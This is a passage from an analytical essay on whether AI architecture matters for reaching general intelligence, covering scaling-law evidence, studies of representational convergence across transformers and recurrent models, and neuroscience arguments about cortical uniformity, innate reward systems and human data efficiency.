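A lower loss usually goes with broader competence. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text the models had not trained on, the loss on that text fell in step with the loss on the training distribution. Chen and colleagues used their small models to predict that the 7.4-billion-weight model would score 0.384 on a collection of question-answering and reasoning tasks, and it scored 0.387. For closely related architectures, a loss curve is a good guide to which model will be more useful.

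Loss is a less reliable guide to ability when comparing different designs, because models with the same loss can differ in ability. Tay and colleagues tested ALBERT, a model that uses the same weights in every layer. As it grew, it got better at predicting text, but its score on one set of language tasks fell from 73.7 to 62.9.

An average over all tokens can also hide an important skill. Suppose that only one token in 10,000 depends on a particular kind of reasoning, and that a model without this skill has a loss 5 units higher on those tokens. Its average loss is then higher by 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that simply repeating a training run with different random starting weights changes the loss by about 0.02, which is 40 times as much. Two architectures could have identical scaling curves even if only one of them ever learned that kind of reasoning. (The frequency and the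 penalty are invented, but many of the skills people care about are probably rare in text.)

A smooth power law also doesn't show that a model is learning anything deep. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks, in which a point hops between the nodes of a randomly connected network. The model only has to learn a table of which node can follow which. Loss still fell as a power law in both data and model size, even though neither the walks nor the network contained any power-law pattern. Counting how often one node follows another also gives a power law, with a data exponent of 1, far larger than that of any language model discussed here. Because the exponent depends heavily on the task, comparing exponents is meaningful only when two methods learn from the same data. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced several of the main scaling results for language using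 two-layer transformers that could see only 100 tokens at a time, which nobody expects to become generally intelligent at any width.

The experiments favour a limited version of the indifference claim. Modern transformers, hybrids and the better recurrent networks usually differ by less than about a factor of two in the computation they need, and a developer with a large budget can make up the difference. The claim fails for the LSTM and probably for the Performer, and nobody could have known this just from knowing that both are deep learning architectures.

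The experiments provide much less support for the method claim. They show that a developer can keep lowering a transformer's loss by adding predictable amounts of resources, but the lowest loss in the formula is only the point at which text becomes unpredictable for any model. They don't show whether a system near that point could do the full range of human cognitive work or learn a new job over several weeks. Nearly all these comparisons also train every architecture to predict text, so they cannot test Sutton's main complaint, which is about that objective.

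## Whether different architectures learn the same things

If architecture hardly matters, different networks trained well on the same data should end up with similar abilities, and probably with similar ways of representing the world. Networks with similar loss curves can still differ in these ways, so researchers have compared the internal representations of trained models and their predictions on individual words. They have found a lot of similarity, along with some differences that result from the architecture.

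### How researchers measure similarity

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for that input. Researchers compare two networks' representations by checking whether inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the third number in one need not correspond to the third number in the other.

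Suppose that two models each give one number to five pictures. (Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and these are invented.)

| Picture | Model A | Nearest in A | Model B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | Dog | 10 | Dog |
| Dog | 2 | Cat | 20 | Cat |
| Horse | 4 | Dog | 50 | Car |
| Car | 8 | Bus | 70 | Horse |
| Bus | 9 | Car | 100 | Car |

The two models give the same nearest neighbour for the cat, the dog and the bus, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score is 3/5, or 0.6. In general, the score is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all items. With k = 2, the models differ only in one of the horse's two neighbours, and the score rises to 0.9. A larger k makes the test coarser. With k = 4, any two models would score 1, since every other picture would count as a neighbour. Two unrelated models would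 score k/(n − 1) on average for n items, which is 0.25 here for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a more global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items, including distant ones. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connector. If the combined network works well, the two representations are compatible.

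### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of convergence. It proposes that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a large enough network infers the reality that produced them.

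Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied. They also gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the images a vision model represented as similar. Even for the best-matched pair of models, only 16% of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched on average, compared with about 1% for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

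"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, whatever their architecture. Networks are also biased towards simple functions, which steers large ones away from needlessly complicated solutions.

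They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Certain networks learn by telling apart pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough capacity and data, such a network gives observations a and b the similarity

S(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together and c is a constant. If lightning and thunder occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, the first term is log 10, or about 2.3. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so both networks learn the same similarities. The architecture doesn't appear in the formula at all. It matters only because the network has to be able to represent the solution and training has to find it.

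Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. They also describe scaling as "sufficient, but not necessarily efficient", because some methods need far more resources than others to reach the same point.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares 78 vision models, but the comparison is weaker evidence about architecture than that number suggests, because the models varied much more in training data than in architecture. Seventeen were vision transformers, and the other 61 were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. Of the ResNets, 49 had the same 18-layer design and differed in the images they were trained on.

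### Doubts about the measurements

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. With a fixed number of test items, one such score, CKA, is higher for wider networks by chance. Some models in the original comparison had eight times as many dimensions as there were test items. Deeper networks also tend to score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and the best of 500 random scores tends to be higher than the best of 50.

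To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the analysis many times, and found the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. They rescaled each real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

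Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 may not be very similar to it. When they increased the collection to 15 million images and captions, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Among recent language models, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models, although this trend partly continued for tests closer to text prediction.

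These results are strong evidence against the idea that images and text lead to the same detailed representation. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that different architectures learn the same things, because pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, either images or text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. But the pairs that Koepke and colleagues name are closely related, such as a smaller and a larger version of the same language model.

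A third criticism, made in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is that matching internal structures are not enough to show that models represent reality, because the models could share spurious correlations. This is also a practical worry for forecasters, since models trained on the same internet text could easily share the same mistakes.

### Direct comparisons of language models

A better test of the indifference claim uses different architectures and the same text. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia, a small transformer, with Mamba, the recurrent design with diagonal matrices. They trained sparse autoencoders for each model. These are small networks that break a layer's numbers down into "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a word ending. They ran both models on a million tokens and looked for the Mamba feature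 that best matched each Pythia feature.

Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.74 between matched features in Mamba and Pythia. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data scored 0.76, so changing the architecture made little further difference. Both architectures also had a similar circuit for continuing a repeated pattern, although Mamba tends to store information about a token one position late. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually matched less well, even between the two Pythia models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also found no systematic divergence between small Mamba and Pythia models.

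The models' predictions are similar too. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (another modern recurrent design) on the same text in the same order. The models' log-probabilities for words in new sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93. All three architectures also went through the same phases, relying first on how common each word is and later on longer and longer word sequences. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text may be the decisive influence.

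The models had already reached a correlation of 0.93 by step 80 of 4,000, so this high correlation can't show that they share advanced abilities. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning explained more than half of the variation in the predictions for nearly all of training. Any competent language model has to learn these regularities. The models in both comparisons also had fewer than 200 million weights.

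Larger datasets can also reduce differences between vision architectures. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 vision models and measured how well each matched recordings from monkeys' brains and primates' behaviour. Convolutional and recurrent networks matched better when data were scarce, and the gap narrowed as the data increased. This is only indirect evidence of convergence, since two models can match a brain equally well while differing from each other.

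### Where a transformer and a hybrid differ

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for the differences that an average conceals. They gave the same texts to Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, the closely matched pair with 7 billion weights, and calculated for each token

Δ = log p(hybrid) − log p(transformer)

where p is the probability that each model gave to the correct token. The average was 0.0384 for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 for function words, such as "the" and "of". The hybrid thus gave the right content word about 3.9% more probability than the transformer did, and the right function word about 2.4% more. Content words kept their larger advantage after Li and Merrill controlled for frequency, difficulty and position.

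The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared on words that completed a long phrase from earlier in the text, which attention can look up. It was also smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones. In purpose-built tests, the hybrid was generally better at recalling which person had which role and which object had which property, but the transformer was better at choosing the correct closing bracket at every distance from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

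Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help a model keep track of the people and things in a text, which is useful for predicting content words. They also prove that if a model can tell which class of words comes next, missing other information about the context can add at most log V to the ideal predictor's loss, where V is the number of words in the class. This limit is about 0.7 nats for a class of two words and 9.2 for a class of 10,000, so a better architecture could improve predictions of nouns much more than predictions of pronouns.

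Li and Merrill also compared three smaller models, each with 1 billion weights: a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent network had about the same average loss. But on words that completed a repeated five-word sequence, the recurrent network's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher, so the transformer gave those words roughly 10% to 20% more probability. The recurrent network made up for this by doing better on content words that didn't repeat earlier text. Li and Merrill had chosen those word classes because the larger hybrid did well on them, which probably exaggerates the recurrent network's advantage there, but the two architectures still had different strengths at nearly equal loss.

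### State tracking in theory and in practice

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests whether a model can follow a long series of changes to some variables. It has four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a variable never changes. At the second, it can receive a new value (x = 2). At the third, it can change by some amount (x = x + 5). At the hardest, two variables can swap values.

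The researchers first trained models with 275 million weights directly on these tasks, using lists of 8 to 256 changes, and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. On the first three levels, recurrent networks and hybrids stayed almost perfect on much longer lists than they were trained on. Transformers failed beyond the training lengths, either immediately or at roughly ten times the length, depending on how they encoded position. On swaps, transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the training lengths. The recurrent networks did, and those with the extra factor of two in their updates kept working up to about ten times the training length. The theoretical limits on transformers thus affected trained models, as they did in Merrill and colleagues' tests on short programs.

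But the gap mostly vanished in models trained on ordinary data. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both did well on the easiest level, reached about 90% on the second and did no better than guessing on swaps, even in short lists. The hybrid's architecture can represent the solution, but the model didn't learn it in training. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easier levels but failed on the two harder ones once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

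For the two Olmo models, training therefore mattered more than architecture on the hardest task. This gives some support to the indifference claim, though two models that both fail can't show that architectures have equal potential. It is also unclear how much the weakness matters in practice. Many samples of real Python code resembled the harder levels, but a model that can run code doesn't have to do the tracking itself.

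### Reasoning and memorisation in looped transformers

A looped transformer reuses its layers, so it can take more processing steps without needing more weights, as an ordinary transformer would. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped models with an ordinary transformer of 24 layers and about 1 billion weights, all trained on 250 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on questions that require memorised facts, on mathematical word problems, and on simple artificial reasoning tasks, such as following a chain of variable assignments.

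| Model | Memorised facts | Word problems | Artificial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers, run once | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

The first three models use about the same computation per token. The looped models came close to or beat the ordinary one on word problems and did better on the artificial tasks. They were worse at predicting text, and the four-layer looped model was much worse on memorised facts. When Saunshi and colleagues compared models at the same loss, the looped ones were better at word problems and reading comprehension.

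The four-layer model memorises less than the 24-layer model because it has only a sixth as many layers of weights in which to store facts. With the same number of weights, looping improved its memorisation score from 1.8 to 6.7. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that looped and ordinary transformers memorise similar amounts per weight. A model that looped only its middle layers scored 11.0, almost matching the 24-layer model with half as many weights.

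Saunshi and colleagues got much of the same benefit without looping. They trained the ordinary 24-layer model with an extra term in its objective that rewarded similar weights in successive blocks of layers. The model's score on word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4, with almost no change in its ability to predict text. The training objective can therefore sometimes supply an inductive bias that was first found in an architecture, which makes that architecture less necessary.

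### Shared data and untried architectures

Shared data and objectives seem to explain most of the convergence. The vision model and the language model that Koepke and colleagues mainly used are both transformers, but they were trained on different data with different objectives, and they barely agree on which items are closest to one another. Pythia and Mamba have different architectures but learned to predict the same text, and their features match almost as well as those of two Pythia models. The two studies used different measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the test data also shape a representation, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement.

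This explanation fits the limited indifference claim that architectures able to learn a task well will mostly learn the same regularities, because those regularities are in the data. It doesn't imply that every architecture can learn the task. Architectures differ where one has a specific difficulty, such as copying for a purely recurrent network or tracking swaps for a transformer. These differences are modest in ordinary text but could matter more in tasks that depend heavily on one of these skills.

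The comparisons also cover a narrow range of designs. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all pass text through a stack of layers and are trained by gradient descent to predict the next token. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences, and the "hardware lottery" that favours designs suited to existing chips, may have contributed to the convergence. The three designs had also already succeeded, so agreement among them provides little information about an architecture that nobody has tried. If a new design learned something important that current models miss, its representations might look unusual, and researchers couldn't tell from a similarity score alone whether it had succeeded or failed.

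The evidence is thinnest for systems that learn from the results of their own actions, the kind Sutton wants to build. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models that predict the effects of actions as "largely unexplored". So far, researchers have measured agreement mostly between models that learned from fixed collections of text and images.

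## Evidence from brains

Both sides of the argument about architecture cite the human brain because it is the one undisputed case of general intelligence. Some researchers think it is mostly a general learning system that evolution made larger, much as developers enlarge a neural network. Others think it depends on structure that exists before any learning and has no equivalent in language models.

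### A common circuit in the cortex

The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles much of vision, hearing, planning and language. In 1978 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it works in broadly the same way. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). On this view, an area handles sight or sound because of the signals it receives. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, traces part of his case to anatomists who had counted the cells in narrow cylinders of cortex and found about 110 per cylinder almost everywhere.

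The inventor Jeff Hawkins popularised the proposal in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, crediting Mountcastle with the idea of a common algorithm. But Information Philosopher points out that Mountcastle claimed only that the processing is similar in kind, which leaves much more room for differences between areas.

Later anatomy has found many such differences. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that the cylinders in the primary visual cortex of primates contain about 270 neurons, compared with 80 to 120 elsewhere, and concludes that recent work does not support a uniform cortex. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, argue that the column, Mountcastle's proposed building block, has failed in that role for decades. No visible boundary separates one column from the next, and many areas are not organised in columns. Some neuroscientists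 now prefer the "canonical microcircuit", a typical pattern of connections between types of neuron, but it is unclear whether all mammals share it. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* argues that the sensory areas share a circuit but concedes that the frontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, seems to perform different computations.

Some of this variation supports the indifference claim by showing that a conspicuous structural difference can have little effect on ability. Certain primates have stripes of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, and related species without the stripes see about equally well. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined also lacked the stripes.

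Studies of gene activity show how cortical areas come to differ. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, mapped 4.2 million cortical cells in mice. Most areas shared their neuron types with several others, but the mix was distinctive enough to predict which area a sample came from. When they removed both of the mice's eyes at birth, the mix in the visual areas shifted towards that of neighbouring areas in the same group. So signals from the eyes help make visual cortex distinctive, but they don't create all the differences between areas. In people, Palmer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality*, compared nine cortical regions and found that the visual cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex had most of the region-specific gene activity.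 They note that it is still unclear how much of the variation comes from the inputs each region receives.

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, independent researcher Jaeho Seol (2026) cites the variety of cortical structure to argue against using one transformer design for text, images and sound. Seol proposes connecting modules with different designs, each suited to its task, but accepts that anatomy does not reveal which algorithm an area runs. Two areas with different numbers of cells in each layer might learn in the same way, just as two transformers of different shapes do.

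### The rewired ferrets

The best-known experiments on this question come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Signals from the eyes and the ears normally pass through separate relay stations in the thalamus on their way to the cortex. In newborn ferrets, the researchers cut the auditory relay off from its usual inputs. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead, and its connections to the auditory cortex, which the researchers had not altered, then carried visual signals.

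Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle. Roe and colleagues reported in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (1992) that cells in the rewired auditory cortex did too, and were about as selective. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur mapped the preferred angles across the surface of the cortex. In normal visual cortex, the angles rotate around points called pinwheels, which number about 4.5 per square millimetre. The rewired cortex also had pinwheels, but only about 1.1 per square millimetre. Its long-range connections were less regular than those of normal visual cortex but more regular than those of normal auditory cortex. The new input had changed the wiring a great deal, but had not made the area a copy of visual cortex.

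The laboratory rewired only one side of the brain to find out what the animals could see, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains. The researchers trained ferrets to go one way when the normal side received a light and the other way when they heard a sound. When shown a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went the way they had learned for light. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced their responses to light on that side but not their responses to sound, so they had been using that cortex to see. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but their vision was less sharp than normal.

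Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. The main test required the ferrets only to detect a light and did not show that they used the cells tuned to angles. Makin and Krakauer suggest that the auditory cortex applied a generic operation, signal detection, to a new input. The original researchers had already suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever signals they receive.

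This is a good objection to the claim that any piece of cortex can learn any task, but a much weaker one to Mountcastle's idea, because an operation that works on both sound and light is what a common circuit would provide. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, a paper on whether different structures can produce the same mental capacity, accepts the poor eyesight as a reason to deny that the ferrets had ordinary vision in a different place. But the experiments don't show whether the cause was the surgery, the sparser input from the eyes or a real limit of the auditory cortex. They also don't show whether the same circuit could learn language or planning.

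### The universal learning machine

Cannell cites the ferrets in his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, as part of a larger argument that contrasts two hypotheses. On the "evolved modularity" view from evolutionary psychology, the mind contains many specialised programs, such as ones for recognising faces or choosing mates, and learning mostly adjusts them. On the "universal learning" view, which Cannell favours, people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and evolution supplies the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits.

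He also cites blind people who navigate by clicking and listening to the echoes. Brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in areas that sighted people use for vision. Makin and Krakauer reply that much of the cortex already handles several senses, so losing one sense may strengthen abilities that were there from the start. They describe a study of mice in which a small stroke destroyed the patch of cortex that serves one whisker. Neighbouring cells did not switch to that whisker. When the mice had to rely on it, the cells that already responded to it did so more strongly.

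The same brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, which Cannell concedes seems to favour modularity. He thinks this is because the areas receive the same inputs through the same major connections, so they learn similar things. Brain damage provides a related argument for modularity, since an injury to one area can remove a particular ability, such as recognising faces. But this kind of evidence can mislead. Seol describes a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled individual transistors in a simulation of an old microprocessor. Disabling some of them stopped the game *Donkey Kong* but not another game. These transistors performed general operations that the other game didn't happen to need, rather than anything specific to *Donkey Kong*.

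Even if Cannell is right about the brain, his conclusion is mainly the existence claim. He writes that simple architectures combined with universal learning are "a path (and perhaps the only viable path) to AGI". Many architectures are simple, and the brain he describes has a separate memory system, a reward system and a central controller, the basal ganglia, which learns to route information between areas. A transformer has none of these as separate parts, though training might produce something that performs the same functions.

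### Reward and steering systems

Some researchers accept that the cortex is a general learner but still think that innate structure is essential. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, divides it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He estimates that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. It begins life with almost no useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains circuits that evolution specified in much more detail. These circuits control innate reactions and generate the reward signals that train the learning subsystem.

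Small innate circuits that contain almost no knowledge of human society might still have a large effect on what a child learns about it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* mentions that babies only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. A circuit that detects two dark spots above a third can be very simple, but it makes babies look at faces more often, which gives the cortex more examples for learning to recognise individual people. If other innate circuits make company and approval rewarding, the child has a reason to learn what people want and what they mean.

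Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher, has developed a similar view. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain optimises cost functions, much as machine learning does, but that these functions differ between brain areas and change as a person develops. They also proposed that this optimisation happens within an architecture that evolution has matched to the problems animals face. By contrast, a language model's pretraining uses one cost function for the whole network.

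These arguments challenge the method claim more than the indifference claim. Reward signals are part of the objective, and a preference for faces changes the training data, so in principle a developer could add both to a transformer without changing its architecture. It is unclear whether the additions are necessary. People may need innate social rewards because babies cannot read, whereas LLMs get a great deal of information about human goals from text. Marblestone told the publication Transformer that people are not necessarily better at learning in general, but "might be better at learning the things that are relevant in the human world". An innate interest in faces does not help predict how a protein folds, for example. Byrnes is more sceptical of LLMs. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly simple general algorithm that AI researchers have not yet discovered, so he accepts most of the case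 for a general learner but still rejects the method claim.

### How much data people need

Children learn language from far less text than LLMs do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition in training language models on small datasets. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, the two models compared earlier, each trained on about 6 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 4.5 trillion words, or 45,000 times as many as the child hears.

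Driving seems to show a similar gap. The Transformer article reports that its author needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's driverless cars have travelled more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far. But this comparison exaggerates the gap, because Waymo's cars were carrying passengers long before they reached that total, and a learner driver already has more than 15 years' experience of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do.

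The same point applies to language, because a child also learns from seeing, touching and acting. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. If the extra data explained the child's efficiency, the gap between children and models would mostly disappear. Vision probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because much of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, and children who are born blind still learn to speak and reason.

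BabyLM tests how much of the gap better methods can close. Entrants in its main tracks may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The best entries in the first competition, in 2023, used a modified transformer and scored higher on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many other entrants arranged the text from simple to difficult, as parents might, and mostly gained little. The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Entries that used more computation also tended to do better.

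So LLM developers use far more text than grammar alone requires. But the BabyLM tests mostly cover grammar and short language-understanding tasks, and a model that passes them cannot do most of what a 13-year-old can. The best entries were also trained on the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The results still count against the plain form of the indifference claim when data are scarce, because changes to both the architecture and the objective helped. A developer with trillions of words may not notice those differences, but nobody has that much text about a new job or a new scientific field.

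### Evolution as prior learning

A common reply is that people inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of learning by evolution, so pretraining an LLM might correspond to evolution plus childhood. The fair comparison would then be between an adult and a pretrained model learning a new task. A pretrained LLM can often learn a simple task from a few examples in its prompt.

The size of the genome limits this reply. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 2 bits per letter. That is about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, for the entire body. Cannell estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing just one bit for each synapse would take about 16,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. He argues that genes can specify every connection in a brain of up to about 1,000 neurons,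 but that in a large brain they can only give general rules for building whole areas. Evolution therefore cannot pass on a trained brain the way a developer copies a trained network. Even Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, takes up 18 times as many bits as the human genome.

Pretraining sets every weight in the network, so in this respect it is more like a child's learning than like evolution. Evolution is more like the developer's choice of architecture, objective and learning algorithm. On that reading, the large difference between the amounts of data that models and children learn from still needs explaining, and part of the explanation may be that evolution produced a better design.

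But a small genome can still make learning much easier. The rule behind convolution takes only a few lines of code and greatly reduces the number of examples a network needs. Achille and Soatto's theorem about search supports the same point in theory. The calculation therefore rules out a large store of innate knowledge, but not powerful innate biases. If such biases explain why people need so little data, a developer has to find them, have a model learn them from data, or make up for their absence with scale. We can't tell from the genome which of these would take the fewest resources.

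### The free energy principle

Some theories of the brain are so general that they don't choose between mechanisms. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that any living thing that persists must, in effect, keep its observations unsurprising. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the organism's model of the world gives it. This is the same quantity as a language model's loss on a token. Calculating it exactly is often too hard, so the theory uses an upper bound, the free energy:

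F = −log p(o) + D

Here D measures how far the organism's beliefs about the causes of the observation are from the best possible beliefs. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise.

Suppose a person at night thinks there is a 90% chance that only the cat is moving about and a 10% chance of a burglar, and then hears a noise. The cat would make such a noise with probability 0.2, and a burglar with probability 0.8. The total probability of the noise is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and its surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If the person keeps the old beliefs, D is 0.12 and the free energy is 1.47. Raising the probability of a burglar to 31%, the correct value by Bayes' rule, reduces D to zero and the free energy to 1.35. The person can also act to make future observations less surprising, for example by locking the door.

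Friston has applied the free energy principle to single cells as well as brains, so even a bacterium is supposed to satisfy it. Training a transformer or a recurrent network to predict text also lowers its average surprise, as does running Solomonoff's ideal learner. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect one of these learners to reach general intelligence before another.

Defenders reply that this criticism mistakes a principle for a theory of a mechanism. Friston compares it with the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't predict how any particular object will move until a physicist specifies the forces involved. In neuroscience, the extra detail comes from theories such as predictive coding, in which higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower ones and receive the errors in return. Experiments can test that theory, and it could turn out to be wrong even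 if the principle is sound. This defence is reasonable, but it means that any conclusion about the right design has to come from the added theory. Principles such as "learning from data works" and "more computation gives better results" also need an added theory before they can support a conclusion about design.

### Objections that would also apply to people

In his 2023 essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Joar Skalse collected ten arguments against the view that scaled-up LLMs will reach general intelligence. He considers none of them decisive, and says he set out to make the sceptical case better known, not to give a balanced view.

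Proponents of scaling often argue that predicting the next word well enough would require every human intellectual skill, and that LLMs keep getting better at it. Skalse replies that a giant lookup table also gets better as it stores more text. With unlimited data it would predict as well as any model could, but nobody could ever collect enough. The case for scaling therefore needs evidence that LLMs will reach the required level with a practical amount of data and computation. This argument is sound, and it applies to every claim that a method will succeed "with enough scale". He also warns that a method can succeed at an easy version of a task and never manage the full one. Decision trees, which classify things by applying a series of simple tests, can correctly label 45% of the images in a standard collection, but he says they cannot reach 99%.

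In his last four arguments, Skalse claims that neural networks lack something that intelligence needs. The first comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can think of a blue block on top of a red one can also think of a red block on top of a blue one, which suggests that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that people can recombine. Skalse argues that neural networks don't represent things this way. He also argues that they resemble fixed circuits more than programs with variables, that they may memorise cases without understanding them, and that training a network on new material tends to erase what it learned before.

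A commenter on the essay replied that all four arguments would seem to show that people aren't generally intelligent either. Brains are also networks of neurons with connections of varying strength, and people also forget things and struggle with unfamiliar problems. The commenter's rule was to give no weight to an argument that would lead to false conclusions about humans.

Each of these arguments has the form "no system with property P can be generally intelligent, and LLMs have property P". The human brain is a counterexample only if it also has P, so this reply works well when P is something like being a finite network of simple units, or having connections that vary continuously. If those properties ruled out recombinable thoughts, people couldn't have such thoughts. An argument against all neural networks therefore has to explain why brains are an exception.

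The reply fails when P concerns how a system learns. Skalse answered that a brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent. Evolution might have built in the structures needed for recombinable thoughts, which gradient descent might be unlikely to find. If so, the human example is irrelevant. But Skalse would then need evidence about gradient descent, and in the discussion he mostly offered intuitions about which representations it tends to find.

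Skalse's best concrete example of failure is a fully connected network that has to copy a binary number from its input to its output. If every number in the training data is odd, the last digit is always 1. The network can learn to output 1 there regardless of the input, in which case it gets even numbers wrong. The human brain doesn't refute this, because nobody claims that the brain is a plain network trained this way. But the example shows a fault in one architecture on one task, and a transformer may not share it. Skalse's other examples come mostly from GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so they are weak evidence about current models.

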